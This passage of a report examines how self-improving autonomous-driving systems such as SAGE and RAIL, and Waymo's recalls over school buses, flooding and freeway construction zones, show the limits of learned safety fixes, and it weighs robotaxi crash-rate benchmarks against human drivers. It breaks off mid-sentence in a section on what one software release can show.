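*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Neural-Fly among methods that adapt quickly but do not by themselves determine when adaptation is needed. The paper's method, SAGE, hands control to an expert when its estimate of risk is high, then trains on what the expert did. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained model.

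SAGE uses several models to predict what will happen over the next few steps. It calculates a risk score, which Hu and colleagues call "fear":

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here, ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. A second score, "curiosity", measures how far the latest prediction was from what happened. When that error is large, SAGE lowers the threshold for calling the expert.

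Suppose β is 0.5, ĉ is 0.3 and σ̂ is 0.5, so that F is 0.4. On a familiar road with a threshold of 0.6, F is below the threshold and the car keeps driving. If poor predictions on an unfamiliar road have lowered the threshold to 0.35, F exceeds it and the expert takes over. In later training, the expert's action gets more weight if SAGE estimates that it was better than the car's own choice.

SAGE's uncertainty term is the average of each model's uncertainty estimate and leaves out disagreement between models. This is a weakness because the term would stay low even if the models made different predictions, each with a low uncertainty estimate.

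In one simulated test, the car practised on one route for 1,000 attempts and then switched to another. Its performance fell less and recovered faster than that of the rival methods. However, the expert on the second route was a model that had already trained there. A car facing an unforeseen hazard would have no such expert, unless a person was available and could respond in time.

Hu and colleagues also used traffic from Waymo's public recordings, which they altered to make other drivers more dangerous. SAGE crashed in 13.2 per cent of test scenes with these drivers, compared with 29.0 per cent for the best competing method. None of the competing methods learned from an expert, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of SAGE's timing from that of learning from an expert.

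The only physical test used a small indoor robot moving at less than half a metre a second. It completed all 80 trials, while the best competing method, which also learned from an expert, completed 70. However, 80 successes in a row could still occur with a failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. In one of the four courses, an obstacle repeatedly crossed the robot's path. The expert usually stopped abruptly, but after several cycles of driving and retraining, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead.

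### RAIL: a shield that also learns

RAIL, which Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe, intervenes more gradually. It combines three warning signs, each scored from 0 to 1: a mismatch between planned and actual steering (r₁), a short time to collision (r₂) and unusual lidar readings (r₃). The total risk is

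1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

If the total exceeds 0.3, RAIL blends the car's intended action with a safer one, such as braking harder or limiting speed. Three moderate scores of 0.5 give a total of 0.42, which is enough to trigger this. But if the lidar score is 1 and the others are zero, the total is exactly 0.3, so with these settings RAIL does not react to even the most unusual lidar data unless another score is above zero.

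RAIL's safety layer also learns which safer action to choose, unlike the fixed, verified backup described earlier. It favours actions that were not followed by a human takeover. In simulation, replacing this learned choice with a fixed one raised safety violations from 0.75 to 1.10 per drive.

RAIL also trains the driving model with prioritised replay. It stores past moments and reuses them in training, choosing human takeovers and high-risk moments more often. It also includes some ordinary driving and weights the samples to correct for the uneven selection.

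All of RAIL's tests took place in simulation. The table sets them beside SAGE's.

| Method and test | Setting | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, ordinary traffic | Simulation | 8.8% of drives crashed | 12.4% |
| SAGE, dangerous traffic | Simulation | 13.2% of drives crashed | 29.0% |
| SAGE, obstacle courses | Real indoor robot | 80 of 80 completed | 70 of 80 |
| RAIL, MetaDrive simulator | Simulation | 0.75 violations per drive | 0.76 |
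| RAIL, CARLA simulator | Simulation | 12.38 violations per drive | 11.25 |

RAIL had as many violations as an earlier method, HAIM-DRL, in one simulator. In the other, it had more violations but reached its destination slightly more often. A human driver in the first simulator had only 0.03 violations per drive.

RAIL's clearest advantage came when Wasif and colleagues simulated attacks that sent false steering and acceleration commands. They report that attacks succeeded in 34 per cent of drives with RAIL and 65 per cent with HAIM-DRL. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives HAIM-DRL a driving success rate of 62 per cent in the same test. The two HAIM-DRL rates add up to more than 100 per cent, although by the paper's definitions a drive cannot both succeed and end in a crash or off the road.

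Neither study tested a car on a road. They support concentrating training on risky moments but give little evidence about a car that changes its own driving in public traffic.

### Forgetting and self-shaped data

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, is a greater danger when a system never stops learning. Suppose a car retrains only on its latest 100,000 frames, recorded at ten a second. After less than three hours of dry driving, none of those frames show snow, and each further update can weaken what the model learned about snow last winter, which nobody will notice until it snows again.

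As with releases, the remedy is to mix old cases into the training and test each update on old situations. A car that learns by itself has to reserve part of its memory for those old cases. RAIL's priorities do something similar for risky moments, but a calm, correct drive through snow might get a low priority. Neural-Fly's network does not change in flight, so it cannot lose the patterns it learned.

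A second problem is that a system's own caution shapes its data. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once in every 1,000 passes. A car at 15 mph always stops in time, but at 30 mph it would hit one child in five. Over 10,000 passes at 15 mph, ten children step out and the car hits none. If the car learns only from collisions, parked vans will look harmless in its records. If it is also rewarded for saving time, it may speed up to 30 mph, at which it would hit about two children in the next 10,000 passes.

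Developers can reduce this risk by training the system on cases where children stepped out, as well as on collisions, and by replaying those cases in simulation at higher speeds. They can also set the speed limit near vans with a rule that learning cannot change.

Caution can leave gaps in the data too, as when a car brakes too gently to measure the road's grip. Control engineers have long known this problem, and their solution, called persistent excitation, is to vary the system's movements enough to estimate everything it needs to. Larsen and colleagues describe a ship that must zigzag to learn how its motion has changed. This is safe only with plenty of clear water around the ship, and a car in traffic seldom has that much room.

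### Corrupted data and diverging fleets

Corrupted data can do more damage to a system that is still learning than to a frozen one, because the effect may remain after the fault has gone. Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage from a brief fault. For a longer fault, the system can stop learning whenever a monitor detects a sensor problem, or accept a change only if data from a second, independent sensor support it. Prioritised replay needs particular care because a false lidar obstacle raises RAIL's risk score, and RAIL reuses high-scoring moments more often. Without a separate check, it could train most heavily on corrupted data.

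Vehicles that learn separately also become different from one another. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives four million miles a week, and the developer needs three million miles without one kind of crash to support a claim about that kind of crash. With identical software, the fleet drives that far in about five days. If every car has its own version, each would need about 43 years at roughly 1,300 miles a week.

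Differences between vehicles also make emergencies harder to handle. By 1967, years of modifications had left the three X-15s with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. Orr told NASA that these differences were fine on 99 per cent of flights but led to confusion when things went wrong. A fleet operator can keep its vehicles the same by collecting what each one learns, combining it centrally and returning one tested version to all of them. This is essentially the ordinary release cycle, so it has the same delays.

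### Checking a change before it takes control

In shadow testing, a new version receives live sensor data and produces commands, but the old version keeps control. Engineers investigate where the two versions' commands differ. The method is safe and can use data from every mile the fleet drives. But the new version's commands never move the vehicle, so engineers cannot see what effects they would have had. Shadow testing would probably have missed the X-15's final oscillation, which could develop only while the controller was moving the tail.

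Rollback returns a vehicle to an earlier version if the new one performs badly. It works well for slow deterioration, such as a gradual rise in hard braking. In a fast failure, the vehicle has to detect the problem and switch by itself. Turning off the X-15's adaptive controller would have been a kind of rollback, but once the oscillation started, Adams had only 17 seconds to do it, while in a dive and under great physical strain.

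RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, aims to check every adaptation before it takes effect. Many self-adapting systems follow a loop in which they monitor their surroundings, analyse a change, plan a response and carry it out. In the project's version, the system tests its plan before carrying it out, using a digital copy of the robot and, where necessary, experiments on the robot itself. A separate checker then enforces basic safety rules on every command the loop sends to the robot, in case the test relied on a false assumption. If the system rejects its own plans, engineers can still update it by hand.

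The project's planned trials involve a robot that takes apart old electronics, a group of warehouse robots, an autonomous ship and a robot that works alongside people. Larsen and colleagues describe these plans but do not yet report results. They put "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data would still give the robot a false picture of its surroundings.

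## Why do learned safety fixes fail or create new hazards?

A release can pass its developer's checks and still make a vehicle less safe. Waymo's recalls are the best public record of how this happens, because the company must tell NHTSA what went wrong, when it noticed and what it did. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports six recalls by June 2026, and Waymo filed two more on 19 November.

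A recall of a robotaxi fleet is largely a reporting step, because Waymo owns its cars and installs the software itself, often before it files. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that predates a release of 7 November 2024, but Waymo submitted it in May 2025. The table lists the next five recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the fleet size for the last two.

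| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Pulling away from stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars run; final remedy still in development at filing |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
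| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars kept off freeways; no final remedy by 30 November 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo left the cause field blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. It described each defect but did not say which of the car's priorities engineers had written and which the software had learned from data, so any account of what happened inside the software is partly inference.

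### School buses: an old rule and a new prediction

The school-bus fault arose when the new predictions in the August 2025 release interacted with an older rule against holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to the recall report NHTSA published, a waiting car could pull away because it seemed to be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.

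Waymo's description gives no more detail, but this could happen without a bug in either part. Suppose the rule moves the car whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking a bus exceeds 50 per cent. If the old prediction model estimates that chance at 30 per cent beside a stopped school bus and the new one estimates it at 60 per cent, the car will now move even though the rule hasn't changed.

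The new model could even be better overall. Suppose engineers test both models on a million scenes, 1,000 of which contain a stopped school bus.

| Scenes | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 999,000 others | 49,950 (5%) | 39,960 (4%) |
| 1,000 with a stopped school bus | 50 (5%) | 400 (40%) |
| All | 50,000 (5%) | 40,360 (4.04%) |

Total errors fall by about a fifth, but errors around school buses rise eightfold, so an engineer who looked only at the total in the bottom row would approve the change.

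Testing the whole car can expose such a regression, but only if the test includes enough relevant scenes. If the car pulls away too soon in one encounter out of 200, a test of 100 encounters has a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of showing no failure. It takes about 600 encounters to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A fleet accumulates encounters much faster. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped school bus a week, about 15 would pull away too soon in the first week.

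The time of year may also have mattered. Most American schools are closed for much of the summer, so recordings from the weeks before 20 August would have contained few school buses with their stop arms out. Waymo has not said which recordings it used to test the release.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

The urgent fix made the cars prioritise waiting for a school bus over clearing the way for other vehicles. The same release contained other improvements to driving near school buses, which Waymo did not describe. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

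But incidents continued. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more in November 2025. Cars were receiving the update until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software. The old software cannot explain two later incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. The NTSB says the second involved a bus on a special-needs route.

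In November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was in every affected car. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

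The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. For example, if there were 12 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following twelve, the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.7. The later incidents still show that the fix was not enough.

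One possible reason is that the new priority applies only when the car recognises the flashing lights or the stop arm. If the car misses both, the priority won't make it wait. Another is that the cars had a second fault all along. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. If any of the nine happened before 20 August, the change in predictions cannot have caused it. Both explanations are inferences until NHTSA reports its findings.

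Waymo has reportedly replied that its cars have had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging if true, but citations are a poor measure of violations, because someone has to notice the event and the police have to act on it. The first known case, in September 2025, produced no citation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while school districts in Austin and Atlanta together documented 25 violations, though perhaps over a longer period. The months since March also include the summer holiday, when fewer school buses run.

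Comparing the cars with human drivers doesn't settle the matter either. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Many do, so the human average is an easy standard to beat. If waiting for a school bus is a constraint in Koopman and Widen's sense, a car has to meet it whatever other drivers do.

The Austin school district wanted a quicker remedy, so it asked Waymo to stop operating on school days during the morning and afternoon hours when buses were running. It was still asking in January 2026. Waymo has used similar restrictions for floods and freeways. With a restriction near schools, the company would have lost some of its busiest hours, but the restriction would have worked even if engineers had misunderstood the fault.

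Waymo's filing on the school buses does not mention remote staff, so it does not show whether anyone was advising the cars when they pulled away.

### Ending a safe stop too early

A collision led to one of the November recalls. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

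As in the school-bus fault, the car responded correctly at first but then moved off too early. Engineers can program a car to wait only while it detects a reason to, or to wait until it has evidence that the reason has gone. If a passing van hid the officer for three seconds, the car would move off under the first rule but stay still under the second. Waymo has not published the rule it used, but the collision is what one would expect from the first.

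Under the second condition, the car may never get the evidence it needs if the officer walks away behind the van. It could then block the junction, just as stalled robotaxis have blocked fire engines in San Francisco. A time limit would prevent this but bring back some of the original danger. Asking a remote worker takes longer but is probably safer, provided the worker can see more than the car can.

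### Freeway construction zones

In this case the hazard came back after each fix. The table combines NHTSA's amended recall report from July 2026 with later accounts by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix (six events) | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response |
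| 18 May | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area (seven cars) | Restricted freeway driving the next day; installed new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes (eight incidents) | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed (three cars) | Stopped freeway service and filed a second recall |

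Waymo blamed the May events on the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The June software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

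Another June change improved how cars in a construction zone respond to emergency vehicles. Waymo did not explain the change, but it may be a response to an incident in May that Wilkins describes, in which a couple's robotaxi sped through a San Francisco construction zone while police chased it.

All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Eight closed-lane incidents followed in October and early November. Three more happened three days after the next update, though it is not clear whether those cars had received it. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

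On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from testing or operating its autonomous cars on the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May events, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

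Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets but planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company said none of the closed-lane events behind the second recall caused a collision or an injury. On 30 November it was still working on a remedy.

### When one danger outweighs another

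Waymo's phrase "and/or" covers two different faults, which can be hard to tell apart. Many planning programs add up the penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and driving in a closed lane has a penalty of 50. A lorry drifts towards the car, so staying in lane carries a 2 per cent risk of a collision. The car could instead move through a gap in the cones into an empty lane, which the software estimates has a 30 per cent chance of being closed.

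- Staying in lane: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20
- Moving through the cones: 0.3 × 50 = 15

Suppose a self-driving car drives through the cones closing off a lane because it estimates only a 30 per cent chance that the lane is closed. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 50, the expected penalty is 15, which is too low to deter the car. Better recognition that raised the estimate to 90 per cent would increase the expected penalty to 45, and doubling the penalty would increase it to 30. Either change would keep the car out of the lane, so nobody watching from outside could tell whether the recognition or the penalty was at fault.

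Together, both changes raise the penalty for crossing the cones to 90. If the lorry swerves and the risk of staying in lane rises to 8 per cent, the penalty for staying is only 80, so the car stays where it is even if the closed lane is empty for half a mile. Before the fix, it would have moved to safety. Staying may well be right if road workers are in the closed lane. One fixed penalty cannot suit both situations, so the software has to estimate who might be behind the cones as well as whether the lane is closed.

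These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its own. But the June remedy, as Waymo describes it, is a change of this type because it gives construction zones more weight against other hazards. The instruction to slow down carries a similar risk. A car that misclassifies a row of barrels beside the road as a construction zone could brake in fast traffic with nothing in its way.

The flood may have involved the same kind of conflict. A car that stops on a 40 mph road can be hit from behind, and slowing down looks like a compromise between that risk and the risk of driving into the water. Waymo did not explain the car's behaviour, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the compromise was worse than either alternative in deep water, because a car that slows and continues still ends up in the flood.

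### Fixes that fit past incidents too closely

The road ahead was closed in all the freeway incidents, but the closure was signalled differently each time. In Phoenix there was a sign at a ramp, in the Bay Area there were cones beside the next lane, and on 10 November a group of police cars was driving slowly across the road. A human driver recognises all of these as the same instruction, but a system that has learned signs and cones as separate patterns may need separate training for each.

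Waymo's filings are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. After the Phoenix events, the company improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures, but the following month seven cars entered a construction area by a different route. The June software was broader, but cars again failed to handle closed lanes in October. Waymo has not published enough about the October incidents for outsiders to tell whether they involved new kinds of closure or kinds it thought its fixes covered.

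A fix based on few incidents is more likely to be narrow, and the 24 freeway incidents provide fewer than 24 separate examples. Fifteen of them happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Every car in the fleet runs similar software, so if one car misreads a construction site, those behind it will probably do the same. Engineers learn little more from seven cars at one site than from one. In June, a developer could have believed it had 13 examples to learn from when it had three or four.

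Retesting the new software on the same 13 incidents would not reveal the problem, because a model can pass them all by learning what three particular sites look like. A better test leaves a whole type of closure out of the training data. Engineers could train the software on ramp signs and cones, then test it on barrels, flares and police cars. If it fails, it has learned to recognize particular markers rather than closures in general. Engineers have to hold back examples that would otherwise improve the product, but they can add these to the training data after the test.

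It is also hard to say how much the June software helped. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rates were nearly the same. But if the fleet drove twice as many freeway miles per day in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by about 60 per cent. Waymo has not published those miles, and with so few incidents, chance alone could produce a large difference. The DMV did not need to settle this, because workers were at risk either way.

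### Flood water and a changing world

The dates in the filings suggest that the flood and school-bus failures are of different kinds. The school-bus recall covers software from an 11-week period, which is typical of a regression. According to the flood report published by NHTSA, the affected equipment dates back to March 2022 and includes the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so the cars had probably never had an adequate response to deep water on a fast road.

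On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced weather and map restrictions as an interim remedy. This was faster than any software fix could have been, but it did not change how the car responds. In May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and asked for an amended report describing one. Waymo had shown a simulated flooded street in February, but this does not show that it trained its cars on such scenes.

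A restriction works only if someone can predict where the hazard will be. Forecasters can predict heavy rain, and cities often know which underpasses flood. But a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a blocked drain or a new car park uphill can flood a street that has always been safe. In those cases the car would again depend on its own response to the water, which the interim remedy did not change.

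Freeway construction changes even faster. A closure mapped correctly last night may have moved by morning, so better information about planned work can solve only part of the problem. Waymo's operations were changing too. It had offered public freeway rides only since November 2025, according to Paoletto, and now operates in 15 cities. The June recall covered fifth-generation cars, while the November recall also includes the sixth generation. A fix that engineers had tested on one generation may have worked less well on the next, though no published account shows that this happened.

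Growth alone makes rare faults more visible. The fleet grew by 46 per cent, from 3,067 to 4,488 cars, between the school-bus recall and the November recalls. A fault that stayed equally common per car would therefore have produced 46 per cent more incidents. Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. With that many cars, and at the autumn's rate per car, the 11 incidents in 40 days would become about 49. A developer that grows this quickly has to keep reducing the rate of each fault just to stop the number of incidents from rising.

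### Do the Driver, Simulator and Critic share blind spots?

Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, so all three could make the same mistake. If the shared model cannot tell a closed ramp from an open one, the Driver may take the closed ramp and the Critic may miss the error in the recording. The Simulator may also fail to produce realistic closed ramps for practice.

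Repeated training could then hide the problem. Suppose the Driver makes 100 kinds of error, of which 70 are ordinary and 30 come from a blind spot it shares with the Critic. The Critic catches 90 per cent of the ordinary kinds but only 10 per cent of the shared ones. Engineers fix every error the Critic catches and introduce no new ones.

| Round | Errors at the start | Errors the Critic catches | Errors left | Share of the remaining errors that are blind spots |
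|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 66 | 34 | 79% |
| 2 | 34 | 9 | 25 | 97% |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 22 | almost 100% |

The Critic's error count falls by 95 per cent, from 66 to 3, but the true number of errors falls by only 78 per cent. Nearly all the remaining errors are ones the Critic can hardly detect, so more rounds of the same training would reduce them slowly.

Waymo justifies the design by pointing to its separate Critic and to the outer loop's recordings from real roads, which include events the shared model did not generate. The Critic can also review a recording after the outcome is known. If it missed a closure sign, it might still detect 20 seconds later that the car was surrounded by construction equipment. Complaints from riders and local people provide feedback that is independent of the model.

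If the three systems share a model, teaching it to recognise a new type of barrier can help all three. Separate models would each have to learn this, and they could still have the same gaps if they trained on the same recordings.

The recalls support the objection only in part. Waymo's checks before release missed the school-bus mistake, but its monitoring after release caught it. The flood is a poor example of a shared perception failure, since the car detected the water. But a Critic can share the Driver's priorities as well as its perception. If both had learned that slowing down was a reasonable response to standing water, the Critic would have rated the car's behaviour as acceptable until the flood carried the car away.

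The construction zones fit the objection best, because Waymo admits that some cars did not recognise them. Its safety committee met the day after the main events in Phoenix and the day after those in the Bay Area, so Waymo learned of them quickly. The filings do not show whether the Critic flagged the events first or whether a passenger, a road crew or the police reported them. Waymo could answer much of the objection by publishing the share of confirmed incidents that the Critic flagged before any person reported them.

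Until it does, reports from outside the company are the best way to catch errors that its own systems might all miss. Austin's school district counted violations itself and sent them to NHTSA, so the regulator learned of those incidents without relying on a Waymo model to recognise a school bus.

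## What do crash records prove about a system that keeps changing?

Crash records cover all of a fleet's driving and show who got hurt, whereas school districts count violations of one rule. Waymo publishes the main public record for driverless cars. Its latest release runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles.

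| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rate taken as exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. The first row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

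Waymo's cars do best, compared with human drivers, at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile.

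*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, because that comparison needs no mileage data and can therefore include every company that reports to NHTSA. This method can show that one type of crash makes up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes, but not that it happens more often.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, most recently Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. The benchmark is then

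human rate = Σ wᵢ × (vehicles in crashes in area i) / (miles driven in area i)

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's own miles in area i. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving there needs a benchmark of 4.8, because that is what human drivers would average over the same mix of streets.

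NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo also divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers probably look slightly safer in those categories than they are.

The calculation counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with that figure would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they should.

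### A second count, by insurers' researchers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed duplicates from the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of the 736 incidents that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent.

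Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Some of the breakdowns are much less certain:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Causing injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
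| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference, so the widely repeated finding that other drivers run into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often could be due to chance. The three cyclist crashes provide almost no evidence either way. Waymo's newer and larger record is more informative about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65.

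No other company can yet be compared in this way. Teoh and colleagues report that other operators publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that passed the test, but we can't calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Tesla's comparisons for its supervised system measure a computer and a human driver together, rather than a car with nobody at the wheel.

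### Is the comparison fair?

Much of the argument is about reporting. Robotaxi companies have had to report almost any contact, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would call the police about those, so counting every report would be unfair to Waymo. But the 32 per cent correction, which raises the human injury rate, is a national estimate that may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Without it the human rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's is still 74 per cent lower.

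The choice of streets makes more difference. Waymo puts the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars work. IIHS found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, based on 25 crashes, with an interval from about 4 to 58 per cent lower. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be part of the reason. The least favourable pairing of the two sources compares Waymo's own injury rate in the city, which includes minor alleged injuries, with the low IIHS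 benchmark, and Waymo's rate is still 47 per cent lower. The evidence that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much lower it is.

Robotaxis are also newer than most cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, that compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, it had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. These figures imply that newer cars have about 14 per cent fewer damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car, so having newer cars accounts for only a little of Waymo's advantage.

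Empty cars explain part of Waymo's reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside, and those crashes were less likely to hurt anyone. But airbags go off whether or not a seat is occupied, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as its reduction in injuries.

Waymo employees designed the benchmark, and the company chooses what it publishes. Waymo replies that anyone can repeat the calculation, since it releases the data and federal law requires the crash reports. The law doesn't guarantee full reports, however. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to report fully on the pedestrian its vehicle had dragged. In the IIHS study, the judgement of each crash and the human crash rates are independent of Waymo, but the mileage still comes from Waymo. The company's advantage in injury crashes would disappear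 only if it had overstated that mileage more than fivefold, which is hard to believe.

Another objection is that the average human is a poor standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this, and note that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to measure the cars' effect on the roads as they are. Its pre-release tests use an alert, unimpaired driver as the reference, but a crash rate for such drivers can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles they drive.

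### The rule of three

The table has no separate row for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them, and the distance it would need can be calculated.

The Poisson model for needless braking also works for deaths. At a constant rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

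e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, at least one death would occur in n miles more than 95 times in 100.

The human rate in the United States has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. At 1.26, showing that a system is no worse than human drivers takes

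3 / (1.26 per 100 million miles) ≈ 240 million miles

without a single death. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to roughly 376 million miles, whoever was at fault. A national rate is also only a rough guide for city robotaxis, because it includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo's total passed 240 million miles in the first half of 2026. But the rule assumes a constant rate, and Waymo drove those miles using many software releases and more than one generation of car.

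### What one release can show

Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If a release stays in service for six weeks, an assumed figure, it covers 24 million miles. With no deaths, the upper limit is

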